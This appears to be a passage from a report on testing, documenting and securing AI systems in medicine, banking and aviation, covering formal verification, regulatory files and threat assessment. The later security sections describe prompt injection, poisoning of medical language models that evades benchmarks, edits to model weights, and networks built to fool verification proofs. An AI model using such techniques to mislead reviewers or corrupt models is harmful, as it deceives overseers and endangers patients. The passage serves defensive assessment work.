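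*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well as its outputs. This could reveal when the network reaches a right answer for the wrong reason, although a complete account of how a deep network works is not yet possible, according to the paper.

### Structured safety arguments

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the runway camera, these might include claims that the test images cover the permitted conditions, that the monitor detects inconsistent corners, and that pilots have time to abandon the landing. The structure helps reviewers find a missing step and lets developers combine kinds of evidence that no single formula could combine.

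A safety argument does not remove the numerical problem, because the argument may be wrong. Suppose reviewers put the chance of a serious mistake in the argument at 1 in 1,000, and a system with such a mistake would fail once in 10,000 hours. That possibility alone implies an average failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in a billion for a catastrophic failure. To claim that the system meets the limit, the reviewers would have to be almost certain of their reasoning, and no test measures how likely that reasoning is to be right.

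### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the property might be that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk if everything else stays the same. The tool either proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

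One method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can produce. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each pass x on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a tool that uses only the range of each unit will calculate that the output lies between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range into four equal parts and treats each separately, the limits shrink to −0.25 and 0.25, which is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3. Real tools use tighter calculations, but many also split the problem and repeat the calculation on each part.

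Splitting can produce an unmanageable number of cases. In many networks, each unit outputs the larger of 0 and the number it receives, so it has two modes. A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of modes, a number with 91 digits.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose among five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both aircraft.

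Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, those tests would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500,000, by the rule of three. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead tried to prove ten properties of the networks. Their method considers a unit's two modes separately only when necessary, which avoids checking most combinations of modes.

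| Property | Result in 2017 | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "no action" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days |
| With an aircraft directly ahead, in one type of encounter, the network never advises "no action" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| With a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
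| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "no action" or "weak left" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but engineers later judged that behaviour acceptable because the rule they had written was stricter than what they wanted.

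Verification tools are now much faster. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47.

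The winning tool also proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties concerned small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. For some kinds of property, formal verification therefore now works beyond the few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes as its limit. No tool proved any of the 45 properties set for three traffic-sign recognition networks, which were much smaller than the image classifier, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them.

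The tools themselves contain errors. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They penalised no answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Having no penalties is only limited evidence that a tool is correct, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

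A correct proof may also fail to hold when the network runs on a real computer. Verification tools usually analyse a network as exact mathematics, but computers round their results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In one standard number format, a computer that works from left to right and rounds down gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory and misbehave on particular equipment. Every verification tool they tested missed the problem. A developer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but an attacker could use one to deceive a reviewer who relied on the proof.

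### Why nobody can prove "this is a runway"

A property must be stated mathematically before it can be proved. For collision avoidance, engineers can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as limits on a distance and an angle. They can also use the table that a network is trained to reproduce as the complete specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce at least 97% of the entries in simplified collision-avoidance tables, then stored the correct answers for the rest separately. They checked every entry, so the combined system matches the table exactly. The guarantee does not cover values between the listed points.

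No such table exists for a runway camera, and nobody can express what every runway looks like as limits on the brightness of a million pixels. Engineers can state a narrower property, for example that no small change in brightness moves the detected corners in a given photograph by more than two pixels. Bougacha and colleagues note that researchers have proved such properties for networks that locate points on a runway, but a person still has to mark the corners in each photograph.

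A second neural network can supply the missing description by generating the images. In one set of competition problems, a network generates camera views of a taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A tool can then prove how the steering system responds to every image the network could generate. The proof won't cover snow if the network never generates snowy scenes, so someone still has to show by ordinary testing that the generated images resemble real ones.

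### Generative systems

Generative systems make testing and proof harder because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. One correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1 of 20 answers to one question. A tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing a safe answer, and one who asks ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing only safe answers. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching the error. Even 3,000 answers to one question are evidence about that question only, so testers need to ask many questions and repeat each one.

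Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but some variation may remain. Szász and colleagues explain that computers working in parallel can perform the same additions in a different order on each run. If two words are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny rounding difference could change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word.

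Open-ended tasks also lack a clear set of trials. Nobody knows in advance what patients will ask a medical chatbot, so testers cannot draw a random sample of future questions. Assessors may also disagree about whether an incomplete answer counts as a failure. For an AI agent, small error rates add up over many steps. If each step fails independently once in 1,000 times, a 100-step task fails almost 10% of the time. The agent may correct some mistakes, so developers have to test whole tasks as well as single steps.

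Formal verification currently reaches only small parts of such systems. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tested filters that recognise risky medical questions, or people asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each filter is a tiny network that receives a sentence as 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence, drew a box around the numbers for all its versions, and asked whether the filter classified every point in the box correctly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not match any sentence a person could write, and some rewordings may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Neither result covers the answers of the chatbot behind the filter.

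Leaked test questions can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions and the model's training text contained 400 of them. If the model answers all 400 correctly and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 82%, though its accuracy on new questions is 70%. Removing exact copies from the training text helps, but can leave translations and paraphrases behind.

Testers can write new questions after training ends and compare the system's score on them with its score on the public test. A large drop suggests leakage, provided that the new questions are equally difficult. In the 2025 verification competition, participants similarly had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers released the final problems, as Kaulen and colleagues report. For a chatbot, new questions protect against leakage only while the developer doesn't have them. A tester who sends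 them to the developer's servers may have to write new ones for the next version.

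## What must be written down, and whether it can be relied on

Regulators and buyers rarely watch a developer test an AI system, so they depend on documents that describe the tests. In all three sectors, the most detailed documents are confidential. Patients, borrowers and passengers see a short summary at most, and public summaries of medical AI often leave out basic facts, such as how many patients took part in the study. From 28 December 2026, US makers of certified health record software will no longer have to describe their predictive models to the hospitals that use them.

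### What each file contains and who may read it

| | Main documents | Who can read the full file | What users and the public receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system under the EU AI Act | Technical documentation and logs | The provider, public authorities and any notified body involved | Deployers get instructions for use |
| Medical device in the US | Application to the FDA, with test reports and proposed labelling | The company and the FDA | A public summary and the labelling |
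| Bank model | Inventory entry, development records and validation report | The bank and its examiners | Refused applicants get the main reasons |
| Aircraft software | Plans, requirements, tests and the links between them | The developer and the aviation authority | Airlines get manuals and operating limits |

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what belongs in the technical documentation. The provider must describe the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from. The documentation must also include dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, the arrangements for human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Small companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market.

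Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, but the Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A useful log for a sepsis alert would include the patient's measurements, the score, the model version and the hospital's threshold at the time. Without the last two, an investigator could not tell whether the model or the hospital's setting had caused a missed case. Companies must generally keep logs for at least six months. That is short for lending, where a borrower may default two years after the model approved the loan, although banks must also follow the record-keeping rules in financial law.

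Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that deploys a high-risk AI system must receive instructions for use, but the Act gives it no general right to see the technical documentation behind them.

For a 510(k) application, the FDA normally publishes only a summary, which the company writes. The company can omit the summary if it promises to send its safety and effectiveness information, except trade secrets, to anyone who asks. For the De Novo route, FDA staff write the public summary.

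A bank's model inventory lists every model the bank uses. SR 11-7 called for each entry to include the model's purpose, inputs, actual uses, restrictions and validation dates, and the people responsible. An examiner can use the inventory to discover that a model validated for predicting defaults on car loans is now also used to decide credit card applications. The validation report shows what the reviewers tested, what they found wrong and what the bank agreed to fix.

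Aircraft developers send the authority a plan, an index of the exact software versions and a final summary of the work. They keep their other records ready for inspection. For the runway detector, they would add the operational design domain, the data requirements, the training records and the tests of the installed model.

### A file for the sepsis alert

The outline below shows what a hospital might want to see for a sepsis alert like Epic's second model. The performance figures come from the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrative.

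| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimates the risk of sepsis in adult hospital patients every 15 minutes. Not for children. |
| Data sources | The hospitals and years that supplied records, the number of patients, the number with sepsis, and the definition of sepsis |
| Test results by group | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. Separate results by age, sex, race and type of ward, with the number of sepsis cases in each group. |
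| Known limits | Unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. |
| Human role | A nurse examines the patient after an alert, and a doctor decides on treatment. Staff should not delay treatment because no alert has appeared. |
| Version history | The date, content and reason for each change to the model, and the date of each local adjustment or new threshold |

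The file needs to include the definition of sepsis because the one Epic used was part of the problem with its first model. A hospital that knew only the AUROC would have had no reason to question that definition.

### Model cards and the US "source attributes" rule

A model card is a short, standardised description of a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019, with headings for intended use, training data, test results by group and known limits. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices includes an example card that companies can adapt.

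The United States made a similar label compulsory for some hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. The HTI-1 rule gave developers until the end of 2024 to supply "source attributes", which are facts about the predictive tools in their certified software. These include the tool's developer, funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

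The rule covered tools whether or not the FDA treated them as medical devices. Mondaq gave a sepsis risk model as an example, and expected that language models supplied by certified developers to support decisions would usually count too. But developers only had to disclose existing evidence, so if nobody had tested a model at an outside hospital, the developer could mark that entry as unavailable.

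### How ONC removed the requirement

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would abolish the label. According to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one that contained the AI "model card" requirements. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria but still abolished the model card. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The changes take effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule.

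At the proposal stage, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, summarises ONC's reasons for the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

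Most people who commented on the label opposed removing it. Some argued that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a strong objection, because it means that how often clinicians open the label is a poor measure of its value. A nurse has no use for a description of the training data during a shift, but a committee that reads it once can decide whether thousands of patients will encounter the tool.

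ONC also has weak grounds for relying on other regulators. The FDA does not review many of these tools, and did not review Epic's first sepsis model. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals must still do this without the label, which was a convenient place to find out which tools used those characteristics.

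The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for all of HTI-5, so it does not show how much the label cost. Developers had already written labels for existing tools, and most of the remaining expense was for updates and new products.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, especially if changing supplier would mean replacing its entire record system.

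### What public summaries leave out

Several papers have checked public documents on medical AI for basic facts. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covered the 168 devices authorized in 2024. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) looked at studies of radiology products rather than regulators' documents. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined 20 products approved in Japan.

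| Review | What it checked | Share that gave the information |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA devices | Study size: 46.7%; number of sites: 18.4%; demographics: 4.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA devices | Sex: 43.5%; race or ethnicity: 15.5%; both sensitivity and specificity: 29.2% |
| *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* | 505 FDA devices with a reported clinical study | Sensitivity: 36.2%; specificity: 34.9%; AUROC: 16.2% |
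| *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* | 545 studies of radiology AI | Patient numbers and results for the same age, sex or racial group: 14.1% |
| *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* | 20 Japanese products | Complete data on age, sex and race, ethnicity or nationality: none |

The reviews counted different things, so the table does not show a trend. The share of FDA devices whose summaries reported race rose from 3.6% of those authorised up to 2023 to 15.5% of those authorised in 2024. Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with a reported check for bias rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, while the share with reported safety test results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

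Among the devices whose companies reported a study size, the median was 300. If 7% of the patients in a 300-patient sepsis study developed sepsis, the company would have 21 cases for measuring sensitivity. If the model caught 18 of them, its sensitivity would be 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 95%. A reader who saw only "86%" could not tell that the model might miss a third of cases.

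In the review of radiology studies, 392 of the 545 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 83 reported how well the product worked for any of those groups. A hospital can therefore often learn that women took part, but not whether the product was less accurate for them.

Records of a model's data, versions and checks are even rarer in public summaries. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence of six qualities in FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. They counted information on data origins, quality control, logging or continuing evaluation as evidence of traceability, and found some in 43 of 519 summaries (8.3%). That share excludes another 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence, and including them lowers it to 3.9%. The number of qualities covered in each summary did not increase significantly over the five years.

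A test result missing from the public summary may still be in the company's confidential application, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot tell an unpublished result from a test that nobody ran. Longer summaries would not necessarily help. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail and still give readers little basis for judging fairness.

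### Why a complete file can mislead

The company that writes the file usually wants to sell or use the system. It can mislead readers without saying anything false by choosing which results to emphasise. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases everywhere, and its maker tests it at ten hospitals with 50 cases each. By chance alone, the best hospital's result would probably be about 88%. A brochure that gave only that figure would be reporting a real result but overstating how well the model performs.

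Assessors can also mistake evidence of a procedure for evidence that it works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific controls, which examine procedures, safeguards and documents, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor could confirm that a nurse can overrule the sepsis alert without learning whether nurses do so when the alert is wrong. The paper treats controls and tests as complementary, and for robustness it recommends mostly tests.

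A file can also describe an earlier version of the system if the hospital has since retrained the model on local records or the vendor has updated it. The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Smaller changes can still make the test results out of date. If a hospital raised its alert threshold, the sensitivity in its file would be wrong even though the model had not changed.

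Finally, readers usually cannot check the data behind the results. If a developer accidentally put the same patients in the training and test sets, the score would be too high, but the report could look exactly like one from a sound study. Lin and colleagues found that companies had not put test data online for 88.6% of devices, and found no peer-reviewed research on 60.6%. Privacy law often prevents companies from publishing patient records. A hospital can get around part of the problem by running the model on its own past patients, as the Michigan researchers did, and a bank examiner can ask for the loan records.

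### Trade secrets and confidential access

Companies object that detailed disclosure would help competitors copy products that were expensive to develop. A description of the training data might reveal which hospitals a company works with, and disclosing design choices might save a rival years of experiments. Lenders add that publishing a model's exact rules would help dishonest applicants manipulate their scores.

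These concerns justify withholding source code and some design details, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold the facts missing from most public summaries. A competitor could not rebuild a sepsis model from the number of patients in its test or its sensitivity among people over 80. Such figures might hurt sales by showing that the product works poorly for some patients, but buyers need that information.

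A common compromise is to publish the main results and let regulators see the rest in confidence. The AI Act gives authorities access to the technical documentation and the training and test data, and requires them to protect trade secrets. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and audits insufficient. The FDA, bank examiners and aviation authorities also see confidential material, but access for independent auditors is less settled.

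Under this compromise, the public has to trust the regulator to read the material carefully and act on what it finds. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, has been testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. It did not announce this, and the public found out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, Nonalgorithmic reports. The records also showed that in Texas the AI had approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

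Confidential access also requires a regulator with a reason to ask for the file. No federal agency routinely receives a file for a hospital model that the FDA does not review. The hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the vendor's evidence itself, but the vendor can refuse unless the contract gives the hospital the right to see it.

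## Threat and vulnerability assessment

Most of the tests described so far measure how a system performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. Regulators in medicine, banking and aviation also ask for a security assessment, which examines who might attack a system, how, and what harm would follow. Their rules, designed for ordinary software, leave gaps when a system has learned its behaviour from data. In 2026 bank supervisors also faced new AI models that can find and exploit software flaws much faster than before.

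### The usual sequence

Security specialists in all three sectors follow roughly the same six steps. For a hospital's sepsis alert, they might run as follows.

1. List what needs protecting. This includes the feeds of blood pressure and laboratory results, the model, its training records, the alert threshold and the screens on which nurses see the alerts.
2. Build a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the system, by what route and with what effect. A criminal gang might lock the hospital's computers for ransom, an employee might change the threshold without permission, or an intruder at the software company might tamper with an update.
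3. Look for weaknesses. Specialists scan the software for known flaws and carry out a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in.
4. Rate each risk by its likelihood and its harm. An alert that silently stops working is more dangerous than one that is obviously broken, because staff will go on relying on it.
5. Treat the risks. The hospital could let only two named people change the threshold, log every change, and keep a manual sepsis check for times when the alert is down. It may decide to accept some small risks.
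6. Retest, to confirm that each repair works and has not created a new weakness. Changes to the model or the network call for a new assessment.

A threat model has to include its assumptions. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises makers to assume that an attacker already controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay the messages on it. On that assumption, the sepsis software cannot treat a blood pressure reading as authentic just because it arrived over the hospital network.

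An attacker can also disable the alert without tampering with the model. The FDA gives two examples of the damage attacks on hospitals can do. The WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital forced it to divert patients elsewhere.

### Likelihood scores

Rating likelihood is the weakest part of the sequence, because the decision to act on a risk can depend on a one-point difference that assessors probably cannot justify with data. Assessors often score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If a hospital acts on every risk that scores 12 or more, and tampering with the sepsis threshold gets 5 for harm and 2 for likelihood, the score is 10 and the hospital accepts the risk. With a likelihood of 3, the score is 15 and the hospital has to act.

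Past attacks provide little data for estimating how often attacks will occur. By the rule of three, a hospital that has run its alert for five years without an attack can rule out only a rate above about 0.6 attacks a year, or one every 20 months. If all 731 hospitals that were using Epic's second model had also gone five years without an attack, the limit would fall to about 1 attack per 1,200 hospital-years. But attacks on these hospitals would not be independent, because an attacker who found one flaw in their shared product might be able to use it on all of them. Attackers also change their methods.

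The FDA asks device makers to rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than how likely a security incident is. It accepts that nobody can calculate that likelihood from historical data or modelling. It also warns that exploitability tends to rise over a device's life. If a hired tester can exploit a flaw before the device goes on sale, attackers are increasingly likely to exploit it later.

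A runway detector that fails on one image in a million will rarely fail by accident, so it would look very safe in ordinary testing. But an attacker who knew which image caused the failure could present it every time. For this reason, the FDA treats defects found in security tests differently from ordinary ones. A manufacturer may leave an ordinary defect in place if it is rare and has little effect, but may have to fix the same defect if someone could exploit it.

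### Attacks on the model itself

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy it updated in 2025. The table lists the main types in simplified form.

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | The runway detector draws its box around a taxiway |
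| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | The sepsis model learns to give some patients low scores |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model will read | A bank's document reader obeys a sentence in an applicant's file |
| Privacy attack | Uses a model's answers to learn about its training data or to copy the model | An outsider finds out that a particular patient's records were in the training set |

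Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text and cannot reliably separate them. The loan agent in the chapter on banks would be exposed to it because applicants supply the documents the agent reads.

Evasion is hard to define in lending because both honest and dishonest borrowers may change an input to get a better score. Forging a payslip is fraud, but paying off a credit card the week before applying is lawful, and the new figure is true. A bank that classified both as attacks would wrongly flag sensible borrowers.

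Poisoning is especially hard to assess because the usual tests may not reveal it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical language models. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about a fifth of the flagged content was not harmful.

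An attacker with access to a finished model can insert false information without needing its training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model then repeated these facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts.

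Both results matter to hospitals that build on models made elsewhere, a practice that *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes as common among clinical researchers. A hospital can check that its copy of a model matches the publisher's, but this check will not detect corruption already in the publisher's copy. The experiments show that such changes are possible and hard to notice, but not how often anyone makes them.

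### Medical devices: section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the US law on medical devices in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. A device with a USB port that engineers use only for servicing counts, because someone could connect the device even if the maker never intended that.

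A company that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA three things:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including a procedure for outside researchers to report them
- evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems reasonably secure
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other components in the device

If a widely used piece of open-source code turns out to be unsafe, a hospital can search its component lists and find the affected devices the same day, instead of writing to every supplier. The FDA therefore wants the lists to be machine-readable.

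In its guidance, the FDA recommends a threat model and a penetration test to help show that a device is safe. It asks for any outside tester's original report, including how long the test lasted, what it covered and how independent the testers were from the developers. It also asks the maker to analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward when there are too few nurses to watch every patient. A sepsis alert needs the same analysis because a single change to its threshold affects every patient in the hospital.

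Makers must patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and release patches as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk. Failing to meet the law's requirements on security processes and patches is a prohibited act. Companies can also face claims for defrauding the government. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses. The government's case did not depend on an actual break-in.

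Section 524B covers only devices whose makers apply to the FDA, so it would not have applied to Epic's first sepsis model. A component list also provides little information about where a model came from. It can include the name and version of the program that runs the model without identifying the hospitals whose records trained the model. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices does list poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats to consider.

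### Banks: DORA and CBEST

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Companies that supervisors select, mostly large ones, must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years.

A threat-led test imitates the attackers a bank is most likely to face. One team studies who those attackers are and how they work. A second team, the "red team", then spends at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets in the bank's live systems, and only a handful of the bank's staff know about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the bank's defenders review the events together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

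The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014 for firms that are important to the UK financial system. The tests in both schemes have no pass mark and are meant to produce a list of repairs, which supervisors then follow up.

These exercises are more realistic than a scan for known flaws, because they also test whether the bank's staff notice the intruder. They are less informative about models. A red team that reached the server running the default model would normally count that as success and stop. It would have no reason to test whether someone could gradually shift the model's predictions by corrupting its training data, and such an attack might take longer than the test lasts. The three-year interval is also long for a bank that relies on a vendor's language model, since the vendor may replace it several times between tests.

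### Aircraft: DO-326A and Part-IS

Aviation authorities connect security to the hazard assessment they already require. Under the standard DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A, developers work out how someone could interfere electronically with an aircraft's systems. They then rate each result by its effect on the flight, from none to catastrophic. The worse the effect, the stronger the protection and the evidence must be. EASA has included security in its certification requirements for large aircraft since 2021. The FAA has long set security conditions for individual aircraft designs, and it proposed a general rule in 2024.

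The standard focuses on electronic interference and does not cover purely physical attacks, which is a limitation for the runway camera. Someone could mislead its neural network by changing the scene in front of the lens, without gaining access to any aircraft system. The developer would have to address this elsewhere, for example by defining the operational design domain to include unusual markings and lights, or by comparing the camera's result with satellite navigation.

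A second set of EU rules, Part-IS, covers organisations rather than aircraft and requires them to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. It has applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control since February 2026. A company developing the runway camera would have good reason to include its stored training images in this risk management, because tampering with them could affect every aircraft that carries the system.

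EASA plans to amend Part-IS as part of its work on AI. Its list of regulations to be amended includes the Part-IS regulation that covers airlines and air traffic control, but not the companion regulation for designers and manufacturers, who would train the model.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) goes further than the sector rules because it is binding law that names attacks on AI. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

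As with accuracy, the Act does not set a minimum level of resistance. Protection has to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the assessor again faces the problem of estimating likelihood. The draft European cybersecurity standard is meant to provide the detail before the duties apply.

### When a patch means retraining

Security rules are based on the assumption that a company can repair a flaw it knows about. In ordinary software, a programmer often changes a few lines, checks that everything else still works, and releases the new version within days.

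Developers may not be able to fix a vulnerability in an AI model by changing a line of code. If a developer discovers that someone corrupted a sepsis model's training records, it has to find the bad records, remove them and retrain the model. The new model may score patients differently, so the developer has to repeat the performance tests, and each hospital may need a new alert threshold. In the US, the developer may also need FDA permission for the change unless the agency has already authorised it in a predetermined change control plan. For a model used in an aircraft, the developer would have to redo much of the evidence for both the trained model and the installed version.

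The FDA's requirement to patch critical flaws as soon as possible conflicts with its requirement to show that the device works. A maker can sometimes gain time with a measure outside the model, such as a filter that rejects impossible blood pressure readings. Otherwise the hospital may have to switch off the model's alert and rely on manual checks for weeks. This is safe only if staff have practised working without the alert, so preparing for its loss deserves as much attention as planning the patch.

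### What a failed attack shows

If a red team spends 12 weeks attacking a system and fails, the bank learns only that this team did not get in with the methods and time it had. The bank cannot use the rule of three to calculate a failure rate from that result, because the attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and then design an attack to defeat it.

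*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defences for language models. Developers had reported that most of these defences stopped nearly every attack. But when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had shown only that the defences stopped attacks that were not designed to defeat them.

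An assessor reading a penetration test report should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt to it. Formal proofs hold however an attacker adapts, but only for the inputs they cover, which are usually small changes to particular examples. A test result also becomes less reassuring as attackers' tools improve, and those tools improved quickly in 2026.

### How bank supervisors responded to AI-assisted hacking

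In 2026, concern centred on AI models that can find unknown software flaws and write working programs to exploit them. In a June letter to the US Treasury, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could greatly strengthen attackers (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Banks are exposed because they run a lot of old software and depend on many suppliers.

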